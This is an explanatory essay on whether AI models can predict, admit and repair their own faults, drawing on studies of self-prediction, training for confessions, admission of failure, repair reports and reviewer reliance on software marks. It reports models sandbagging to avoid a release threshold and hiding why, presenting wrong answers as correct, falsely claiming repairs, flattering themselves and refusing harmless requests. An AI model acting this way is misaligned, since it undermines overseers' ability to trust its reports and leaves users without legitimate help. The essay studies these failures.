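The researchers then trained three open models on questions of this kind, rewarding accurate predictions. All three improved, but with a weakness that the average doesn't show. Two of the nine tasks require the model to write free text, either its whole answer or a change to the prompt that would alter its answer. The dummy predictor scores zero on these tasks by definition, so any success counts as skill. The last two columns of the table leave them out and average the published results for the other seven.

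| Model | All nine tasks, before training | All nine tasks, after training | Seven tasks, before training | Seven tasks, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

On those seven tasks, training only brought the models up to the level of the dummy predictor, though results varied by task. Part of the gain came from giving fewer unreadable answers, which are scored as wrong. Better predictions account for 88% of the improvement in Qwen's raw scores, but only 45% in Llama's and 38% in GPT-OSS's.

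Even a model's accurate prediction of its own behaviour may not come from self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by changing whom the question was about. They asked models to predict how often they would misbehave, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and the models' real behaviour, where 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

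| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were no better a guide to its behaviour than its answers about AI in general. Recent large models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models did. Asking a model about itself did consistently make its answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

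A reviewer might get a more honest list by asking what AI models typically get wrong in similar tasks. A record of past faults could help more. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own results from other situations, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19, while a different model given the same record reached 0.28.

These experiments test predictions about behaviour, so they apply most directly to forecasts. A model reporting on a finished refund function can read the code and see the divisor of 30, but so can any competent reader, including another model. The results give no reason to expect the model that wrote the code to do this better. Zeng and colleagues also compared models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about one another. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, while Qwen and GPT-OSS each had an advantage in predicting their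 own.

### Weaknesses named before an audit

Zeng and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a failure list. They described a scenario to a model and asked it what it was uncertain about, what it might miss and what could push it into doing something it shouldn't. An auditing model read the answers and then tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model in up to ten turns of conversation. The audited model had no record of the earlier questions. A judging model then decided whether any of the predicted failures had occurred.

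Before any special training, the three open models had accuracy scores between 52% and 56% over 100 scenarios. In 71% to 88% of cases, their answers included a specific way that the model could fail in that scenario. After training on all the prediction tasks, their accuracy scores were between 55% and 61%, but each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the changes could be due to chance.

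An answer needed only one correct prediction to count toward the 56% score, however many other failures the model had missed. The score is therefore not the share of failures that the models predicted, and longer answers had more chances to succeed. The auditor could also make a prediction come true, because it had read the model's answers and aimed at the weaknesses they named in 69% to 89% of the audits.

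Some predictions would also suit almost any scenario, such as a warning that the model might trust someone who falsely claims to be a security expert. Interpreting the 52% to 56% requires knowing how often a fixed list of such warnings, used as the dummy predictor, also contains a failure that occurs.

### Testing whether a list fits only this output

A reviewer can apply the same idea to code. Suppose someone writes five warnings for any function that handles money and dates: time zones, months of different lengths, rounding, invalid dates and repeated requests. A lenient judge might match them to five of the refund function's six faults, missing only the ignored discount. "Time zones" would count as the London date, "rounding" as the yen fault, "invalid dates" as the cancellation before the period began, and "months of different lengths" as both the fixed divisor and the error for 31 January.

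This general list would have a recall of 83%, the same as the twelve-item list in the earlier example. The model's skill would be 83% − 83% = 0, even though its list contains five real faults.

A stricter judge would count an item only if it states what goes wrong and for which input, so the general warnings would score zero. But an item can be specific and still be a guess. If a model divides by 30 in 80% of the refund functions it writes, it can list "divides by 30" every time and be right 80% of the time without examining the code.

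A company can allow for such guesses if it has several refund functions with known faults. For each function, it compares the model's list with a dummy list of equal length, made up of the most common faults in the other functions. If the model's lists have an average recall of 60% and the dummy lists 45%, the model's skill accounts for 15 percentage points, since a reviewer could have got the other 45 from a checklist of common faults.

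When the reviewer has only one function, a quicker check is to correct a fault, such as the divisor, and ask for a new list in a new session. If the new list still includes "divides by 30", the model did not get that item from the code. If the item disappears, the model probably read the line, though a second run may also drop an item by chance. Repeating the request a few times for both versions of the code would show whether the item disappeared by chance.

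### Confessions

A model may also have enough information to report a fault but a reason not to. During training, a function that looks correct may earn as much reward as one that is correct, and admitting a fault could lower the reward. OpenAI designed confessions to remove this penalty. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report with three parts after its main answer:

- the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
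- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

A separate model grades the confession on whether it covers the goals, judges them accurately and mentions the uncertainties. A model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and receives another for the confession.

The grader can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it as well. Barak and colleagues argue that admitting the truth will usually earn a higher reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of getting a fake solution past the tests, so faking earns more reward on average. A false claim of success in the confession might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But a model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, which is easy for the grader to check. If the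 grader accepts that admission 90% of the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than lying, even though the grader is no harder to fool than the tests.

This argument depends on whether the model has evidence of what it did wrong. The researchers found that models confess less often when they fail through genuine confusion than when they misbehave intentionally. This seriously limits how useful confessions are to a reviewer, because the faults in a refund function are more likely to be mistakes than deliberate. For example, a model that assumes a 30-day month may honestly but wrongly report that its code met every goal.

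The researchers' other stated limit, that a model may not mention problems nobody asked about, also affects the list of goals, because the model writes that list itself. If it has no information about the 14-day refund rule, it will not list the rule as a goal or report that the function breaks it. The section on uncertainties gives the model another place to mention problems, but the model still has to identify them.

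OpenAI's main result is that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. A reviewer needs to know what share of its actual failures the model left out, which depends on how often it failed. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, it left out 11% of its failures (4.4 ÷ 40), but if it misbehaved in 10%, it left out 44%.

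Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to say it had failed to meet a particular goal instead of saying it was unsure.

One test seemed to show the opposite effect, with the model less likely to give a full confession after training. The model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the incomplete confessions, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. A reviewer who read such a confession would know about the wrong answers but would probably take them for honest mistakes.

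### How training changes what a model admits

A model may stop admitting failures even if nothing in its training rewards silence. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can check with certainty whether the model failed.

The researchers took a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to report failed attempts, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model tried many puzzles and received a reward for each one it solved, but no separate reward for admitting a failure. The researchers repeated this training 20 times with different random choices, such as the order of the puzzles.

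The 20 resulting models were similar at solving puzzles, with success rates between 34% and 49%, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. When a model did not admit a failure, it either ended its answer without comment or presented a wrong solution as correct. These false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of failures, depending on the model.

After training, ten of the models admitted more failures than the starting model did, and ten admitted fewer. Very small differences were enough to change whether a model admitted more or fewer. In one experiment, changing only how the computer divided up its calculations, which affects the rounding of tiny fractions, made the rate of admission vary from 19% to 85%.

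The same thing happened to a phrase unrelated to failure. The researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in some of its answers, with no rule about when to use it. After further training, some models used it in 90% of answers and others never did. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The habit of admitting failure may therefore drift because nothing in training specifies when to do it.

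Feng and colleagues also found that a model admits a failure in several steps and can stop at any of them. It has to check its answer, reach a point where it could report the result, begin the report and finish it. In the number puzzle, models nearly always reached the point where they could report the result, but differed greatly in what they wrote next. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make the models more consistent, but supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect.

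Giving the model a form to fill in may work better than waiting for it to report faults unprompted. A line that begins "This function gives the wrong refund when" may lead the model to report a fault that a general request would miss. It may also lead the model to invent one, so the reviewer would still need to test the result.

The experiments mostly used small models and simple puzzles, and commercial models go through many other kinds of training. Larger models in the study also varied in how often they admitted failure, but the comparison is less clear because their ability to solve the puzzles varied more too. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts reduced the variation. It also lowered the success rate of the smallest models and slightly raised that of a larger one.

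A company that uses a commercial model usually can't change how the developer trains it, but it can test each new version. The company might keep ten refund functions with known faults, ask each version for a failure list, and count how many of the faults are on the list. A new version may write better code than the last one and still report fewer of its own mistakes.

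## Why predicting a failure does not always prevent it

A model might write in its plan that months differ in length and then write code that calculates refunds by dividing by 30. The warning is correct, but customers still get the wrong refund. A warning can fail because it is too general to point to the mistake, or because the model writes it only after finishing the work. The model may also be unable to fix the mistake, or its written warnings may have little influence on what it does next.

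### General warnings and local mistakes

The model has to apply the warning "months differ in length" when it writes the division, while also handling prices, dates and rounding. The warning does not specify which line of code it applies to.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a general warning helps. The researchers collected science questions that looked answerable but contained a flaw. In one, Jake holds 561 club cards from a collection of only 543, then returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, the same model identified the flaw, that Jake held more cards than the collection contained.

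The table gives the share of flawed questions in which each model pointed out a problem.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a general hint | Asked whether the question is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

The hint was an instruction to say what prevented a valid answer if the question had issues. It helped all four models, but each still missed more than half of the flaws. The scores in the last column may overstate how well the models detect flaws, because every question in the test was flawed and a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. The models are also old, so the gap may be smaller now.

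A forecast is easier to act on if someone turns it into a test before the model writes the code. For example, a test that requires a $21.00 refund for a customer who paid $31 for January and has 21 days left leaves little to interpret. The expected amount should come from the company's refund rule, so that the test doesn't repeat the model's mistake.

### Lists written after the work

If the model writes the failure list after the function, the list cannot prevent any faults unless someone then revises the code. The same is true of OpenAI's confessions.

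A model that accurately describes a past mistake may still repeat it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee then revealed the right matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet when the models saw the answers without any background information, DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88% and got 23% of the matches right, the lowest score of the six and below the 33% expected from random guessing.

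The test used only three pieces of writing. Each session was also separate, so DeepSeek had no chance to learn from its own explanations. But models usually can't learn from their failure lists either, because their next session starts without them.

### Faults the model cannot repair

Sometimes a model lacks what it needs to fix a failure it has predicted. It may correctly report that a refund function ignores discounts but be unable to fix the problem because the function does not receive the amount the customer paid. Someone has to change the program that calls the function to supply that amount.

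In other cases the model has the information but lacks the ability to act on it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. In its tests, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Its proposed explanation is that stronger models avoid shallow errors, so their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct. If this holds for newer models, a better model will make fewer errors but may correct a smaller share of them.

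A reviewer can't easily tell in advance which items on a list the model could repair. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a signal in models' internal activity predicted which errors they could correct, but none of the signals in their visible behaviour, such as stated confidence, did. For most reviewers, the practical test is to request the repair and check the result.

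A model may also fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often left errors in their own output uncorrected, but corrected the same errors when they came from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted many of them to correct it.

### Correct statements and wrong actions

Researchers call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model states the right course of action and then does something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this gap in a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards, checking whether the model's written calculation identifies the best option and whether the model then picks it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write a correct procedure for a problem and then fail to follow it. Running the procedure as a program avoids this, which is one reason to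 have a model write a refund function instead of working out each refund itself.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model with about 20 billion parameters, moving through a small maze, walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three examples can't show how common this is.

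The researchers also interrupted the model's written reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In a typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a warning that appeared later came too late to affect the choice. Reasoning still helped overall. The researchers estimated how much worse each move was than the best one, judged by the model's own apparent beliefs and preferences. This loss fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 with it.

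An artificial experiment gives the clearest example of models saying one thing and doing another. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal state of several open models so that they treated a request for a haiku on one topic as a request for a haiku on another. A model asked for a haiku about a supernova, for example, would write about blockchain. In some runs, Ou also used the prompt to warn the model that something was wrong or to repeat the true topic.

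Ou asked the models to quote back the request they were given. In the runs with a warning, four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters mentioned the true topic in 90 cases, but the haiku still missed it in 83 of them (92%). When one of the smaller models checked itself, it never recovered the true topic in 24 attempts.

The 92% does not estimate how often ordinary models fail to act on their own warnings, because nobody alters a model's internal state in this way when asking for a refund function. But a reviewer who saw only a model's restatement of the request would have had no reason to expect a poem on the wrong topic. The reviewer has to examine the work itself to find out whether the model acted on what it wrote.

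### False reports of repair

A model can also report that it has fixed a fault when it has not. *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026) tested this on Chinese writing tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as a minimum length or a number of items. The program gave a Qwen model the requirements its answer had failed and their targets. The model had to change only those parts and report on each one.

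The model reported 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were not. In 13 of its 27 answers it returned the report without any revised text, and in 9 it broke a requirement it had previously met. It had only 7 billion parameters, so a larger model may do much better. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the check after every repair, which takes little effort when a program can do it.

Even a repair that meets the requirement can damage the rest of the work. When a 14-billion-parameter model rewrote its answers, one AI judge found that 33 of 49 usable answers had become unusable, and another found the same for 20 of 32. Yuan reduced the damage by keeping the original answer unless the repaired one passed every check. With that rule, the counts fell to 12 of 49 and 9 of 32.

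Telling a model which requirements it missed may also lead to better repairs than a general request to try again. Yuan asked the 7-billion-parameter model to answer again and meet all the requirements, without saying which it had missed. Over 329 tasks, this produced a net gain of only two fully correct answers. A system that identified the failed requirements gained 54, but it also controlled the length of the text as the model wrote, which may account for part of the difference.

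### Forecasts that did prevent failures

Models can avoid many failures by forecasting them while still doing the work. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had models write detailed cooking plans for a simulated kitchen, with about 27 actions per task. A program then carried out each plan and counted two kinds of failure. An immediate failure, such as trying to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl, blocks the next action. A latent failure, such as cutting vegetables on a board that still has raw chicken on it, lets the plan continue but spoils the result. In the refund function, the search for 31 February is an immediate failure and the divisor of 30 is a latent one.

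The researchers compared two ways of reducing failures. In one, the model wrote a whole plan, criticised it using a checklist and revised it once. In the other, the model predicted the result of each action, looked for problems and changed the action if necessary before adding it to the plan. The table shows the average number of failures per plan for the two models that benefited most.

| Method | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, latent | Claude Opus 4.6, immediate | Claude Opus 4.6, latent |
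|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| Critique of the whole plan | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| Forecast at each step | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Step-by-step forecasts cut immediate failures by 73% to 80% and latent ones by 69% to 72%. Overall, they removed 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 77% of Claude's, while the critique removed 43% and 42%. Many plans still contained failures, though. GPT-5.4 wrote a plan without any failure in 13% of tasks at first, in 35% with the critique and in 54% with the forecasts.

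The benefit also depended on the model. Llama 3.3 70B still had at least one failure in every plan when it used forecasts, and the critique made its average slightly worse.

### Why forecasting each step worked better

Lu and colleagues suggest that forecasting is easier because the model has to reason about only one action at a time. The table supports this for immediate failures. To see that the cook can't pick up an egg at step 20, the model must remember that the cook picked up a bowl at step 18. A model that updates its record at every step already has this information, while one that criticises the finished plan has to reconstruct it for each action.

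The critique did about as well as the forecasts on latent failures, and slightly better with Claude. The critique's checklist included food safety and appliances, so the model could search the whole plan for raw meat or an oven left on.

A further test with GPT-5.4 measured the effects of the forecasting method's two parts separately. Keeping track of objects reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at about 1.1. Looking for hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55, but barely changed immediate ones. A model writing the refund function would therefore need both to work out what each variable contains after each line and to compare each step with known dangers such as time zones and currencies.

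Letting the model see the result of each action did not prevent latent failures. With one such method, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The model could see when an action was blocked, but not when a board was contaminated. Similarly, a coding agent that runs its function and watches only for error messages would find the 31 February fault but miss the one in the divisor.

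### How far ahead to look

A forecast made at each step can look more than one step ahead. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to advise Claude Sonnet 4.5 before each action. They tested it on website tasks and simulated science experiments.

| Advice to the agent | Science tasks completed | Web tasks completed |
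|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Forecast of the next result | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Forecast up to the next milestone | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Forecast of everything that remains | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Forecasts of a single result often contained too little information to act on. The researchers suggest that very long forecasts accumulate errors and can disrupt an agent that was already taking the right approach.

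Claude, the agent, kept its planned action after at least three-quarters of the forecasts. Of the forecasts that did change its action, 77% were warnings that the planned action would fail or make no progress, compared with 29% of those that did not.

The researchers therefore trained the adviser to stay silent unless it predicted a failure. With this adviser, Claude completed 78.9% of the science tasks and 80.4% of the web tasks. Part of the gain came from a final round of training in which the adviser learned from whether the agent succeeded. Before that round, the agent completed 71.4% of the science tasks, not much more than the 69.2% it completed with advice given only at the start. The selective adviser remained ahead on the science tasks when both advisers received the extra training.

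### Forecasts based on past failures

The adviser learned from examples of the agent succeeding and failing at the same task. The PreFlect agent, which criticises its plan before acting, also relies on past failures. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on 165 questions that require web searches and other tools.

| Version of the agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.1% |
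| PreFlect without the list of past planning errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without the ability to change its plan later | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

The list of past errors made the criticism more useful, but the agent also had to be able to revise its plan when something unexpected happened. The subscription company should therefore give the model past complaints and let it change its approach if a test fails. The full version of the agent cost about 18% more to run than the basic one.

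### Listing harms before answering

The same idea can make a model's answers less harmful. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to do something similar to a pre-mortem before answering. The models had to list the harms an answer could cause, explain the consequences and set rules for avoiding them.

Listing specific harms made three small models' answers to requests for unethical help in law, medicine and finance less harmful. Other models rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average fell by 32%, from 3.22 to 2.19. A plain instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.62. But one 32-billion-parameter model did best with two to five lines of reasoning about possible harms and became slightly less safe with more.

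A model can also avoid harm by refusing to help. The researchers trained one copy of a model on examples that listed harms and another on matching examples that listed positive goals. The two were equally safe, and both refused 98% of harmless requests. A larger model that also went through reinforcement learning still refused 32% to 36% of harmless requests. A refund function that always returned an error would never overpay anyone, so a fair test of foresight also has to measure how much useful work the system still does.

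### How repair changes the list

When repairs succeed, the original list becomes a poor guide to the delivered work. Suppose a draft has ten faults and the model lists six of them, so the list's recall is 60%. If the model then repairs four of those six, the delivered work has six faults, and the list includes only two of them.

| | Draft | After four repairs | After six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
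| Faults in the work | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Faults in the work that are on the list | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Recall | 60% | 33% | 0% |

If the draft has N faults, the list includes L of them, and the model repairs R of those while introducing B new ones, then

recall after repair = (L − R) / (N − R + B)

One new fault would lower recall in the middle column to 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. Precision also falls, because after four repairs only two of the six items still describe the work, though all six were real when the model wrote the list.

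When a model repairs faults on its list, the work improves but the list's recall falls, because the faults the model overlooked all remain. A company that compares models only by the recall of their lists on finished work would therefore penalise the model that repairs the most. It should also count the faults left in the work.

An outdated list can also distort an estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose a model's list has six items, four of which have been repaired, and six faults remain in the work. A person then finds three of those faults, one of which is on the list. If the reviewer uses all six items, the capture–recapture estimate is 6 × 3 / 1 = 18 faults. Without the four repaired items, the estimate is 2 × 3 / 1 = 6, which is correct.

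### Keeping the list up to date

The model should state which version of the work the list describes. If it wrote the list before revising the code, the reviewer needs to know which items remain open and which the model reports as fixed.

Items the model reports as repaired should stay on the list, marked for re-checking. If the model repairs four faults but reports all six as repaired, a reviewer who deletes those items will lose track of two known faults. To check the fixed divisor, the reviewer can enter the January dates again and see whether the refund is now $21.00.

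That check can pass even if the repair creates a new fault. If the model replaces 30 with the number of days in the month of cancellation, the January refund becomes correct. But suppose a customer pays $31 for 15 January to 15 February and cancels on 5 February, with 10 of the 31 days left. The refund should be $10.00. The repaired function divides by February's 28 days and returns $11.07, which is further from the right amount than the original function's $10.33.

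The original list could not have included this fault, so the reviewer also needs a fresh list, which the model should write in a new session from the final code and the original request. A fresh list can reveal what the repairs broke, but the model has already missed most of the older faults that remain and may well miss them again. If the reviewer can get only one list from a person or a different model, it is better to request it after the repairs.

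## How a list changes what reviewers find

A correct and up-to-date list can still do harm if it draws the reviewer's attention away from the faults it omits. Researchers have rarely tested this with lists that models write about their own work. The closest evidence comes from studies of people judging an incomplete diagram, doctors reading X-rays on which software had marked suspicious areas, and people reviewing code or summaries that came with a model's comments.

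### A diagram with missing branches

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

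Other students saw a diagram with three of the six branches removed. Ignition trouble still stops cars when the diagram leaves it out, so its share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it did not. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the reduced diagram | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full diagram | What it should have risen to | What it rose to |
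|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches still on the diagram. When the diagram omitted the ignition and starting system, for example, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. The instructions included a general warning that the diagram's categories probably did not cover every possibility, but this was not enough to correct the error.

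Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures show the mechanics doing somewhat better. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same reduced diagram moved 16%. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because only 16 of them saw that diagram, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

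In a second study, people who saw a reduced diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A short failure list might likewise make the work look safer than it is.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for the error. People may fail to think of causes that the diagram doesn't show, which psychologists call a problem of availability. They may find the categories ambiguous and count a missing cause under a branch that remains, for example by filing a loose ignition wire under "battery". Or they may find the diagram credible and assume that its designer included everything important.

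To separate these explanations, the researchers varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and observed separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to it where the categories overlapped. Credibility explained none of the error. If the same holds for failure lists, a reviewer who distrusts the list may still overlook what it omits, because distrusting a list doesn't help the reviewer think of what is missing.

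The participants in these experiments estimated percentages from memory, whereas a reviewer can look at the code. A reviewer who sees a line that multiplies by the list price may think to ask about discounts even if the failure list does not mention them. Studies of people searching real material are needed to show whether a list also affects what they find.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

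Radiologists have worked with something like a failure list for decades. Software marks areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that might be cancer, and the radiologist then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, chose 60 cases on which the software had done unusually badly. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place. Twenty readers who examined the cases with the software's marks called back, on average, only 52% of the patients with cancer.

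The researchers had not expected such a low figure, and the cases might have been hard, so they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. This group caught significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had missed.

The researchers had not originally planned the second group, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with marks did worse even though more of them were radiologists, the most highly qualified readers (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19 in the group without marks). This obvious difference between the groups therefore doesn't explain the result.

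The readers with marks also had reason to expect better from the software. All of them had taken part in an earlier trial in which it missed roughly a third of the cancers. This time it missed two-thirds, and the researchers had chosen the cases to hide the change. A company could have the same problem if a model's lists have been good for simple functions and the company then asks for a list for a complicated one.

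In the earlier trial, fifty readers examined 180 cases twice, once with marks and once without, and on average the marks made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the readers' paper forms and recorded which spots each reader had noted. For the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed, the totals were almost the same with and without marks.

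| Decision on a patient with cancer | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Called back because of the cancer | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Called back because of something else | 196 | 196 |
| Not called back | 704 | 692 |

The similar totals hid two opposite effects. Readers were more likely to examine a spot if the software had marked it. A correct mark made them more likely to detect the cancer, especially when a less accurate reader faced a subtle case, but they became less likely to detect a cancer if the software left it unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues think these gains and losses plausibly cancelled out.

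This is stronger evidence than the 2004 comparison because the same people read the same images in both conditions, so the hard cases were equally hard both times. It also suggests that averages can mislead. A company might find that its reviewers catch as many faults with a list as without one and conclude that they ignore the list, when they are actually catching different faults.

A reviewer can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. In about one in seven of the decisions to call a patient back (the middle row of the table), the reader had noted a harmless spot and missed the cancer. The same thing happens when a reviewer rejects the refund function because of an imaginary leap-year error, and the programmer who gets the function back will change code that already works.

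### Readers who benefited from the marks

Other studies found clear benefits. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes work by Freer and Ulissey in which the software raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%. According to the review, this figure comes from 49 lesions, of which radiologists detected 41 on their own and the software detected 40, and the two sets were different enough to complement each other.

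In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) tested newer software on chest X-rays. Twelve doctors read 200 images without the software and then again with its marks. Their combined score for finding lesions without raising false alarms rose from 0.746 to 0.810. Doctors with less than six years of experience gained most, from 0.680 to 0.779. The gain for the more experienced doctors was smaller and could be due to chance.

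The marks helped only when the doctors accepted them. On 117 occasions the software marked a lesion that a doctor had missed, and the doctor accepted the mark 78 times. Doctors accepted 74% of these marks when the lesion was distinct but only 55% when it was obscure. Reviewers may likewise reject a correct item on a failure list if the fault is hard to see even once pointed out.

The software missed 13 lesions in this test, and at least one doctor found 12 of them. However, the doctors had read every image before they saw any of its marks. Toda and colleagues warn that readers who see the marks from the start may not pay attention to lesions that the software misses.

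*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes a much larger study, in which readers examined about 10,000 mammograms, again before seeing the software's marks. The readers called back 82% of the patients whose cancer the software had marked correctly and 15% of those whose cancer it had not marked.

The 67-point gap does not measure the harm done by missing marks. Many of these women were diagnosed years after the mammogram, on which the cancer may have been barely visible or absent. The software marked 94% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screening, but only 17% of those that came to light later. The cancers without marks were therefore mostly ones anybody would have missed. Gilbert and colleagues emphasise that the readers caught 29 cancers without a correct mark, and take this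 as a sign that the lack of a correct mark had not misled the readers.

Results outside such experiments have been worse. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients. The study found no benefit from the software and a significant drop in the share of cancers detected. For chest X-rays, *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* notes that the effects of such software range from significant improvement to none, apparently depending on the software, the readers' experience and how visible the lesions are.

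### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

The most direct test with code is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took six small programs, including a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe, each in two programming languages, and planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. The versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or an outdated comment. About a quarter to a third, depending on the language, made a program work incorrectly.

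Twenty-nine developers, with 11 years of programming experience on average, wrote 72 reviews of these programs. The researchers divided the reviews equally among three conditions:

- The developer reviewed the program unaided.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had asked only for "a detailed code review".
- The developer started from a complete list. The researchers wrote it themselves to cover every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatic.

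Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

| Result | Unaided | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Different lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
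| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from those reviews found about as many as developers who had no help. GPT-4 missed one planted fault that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

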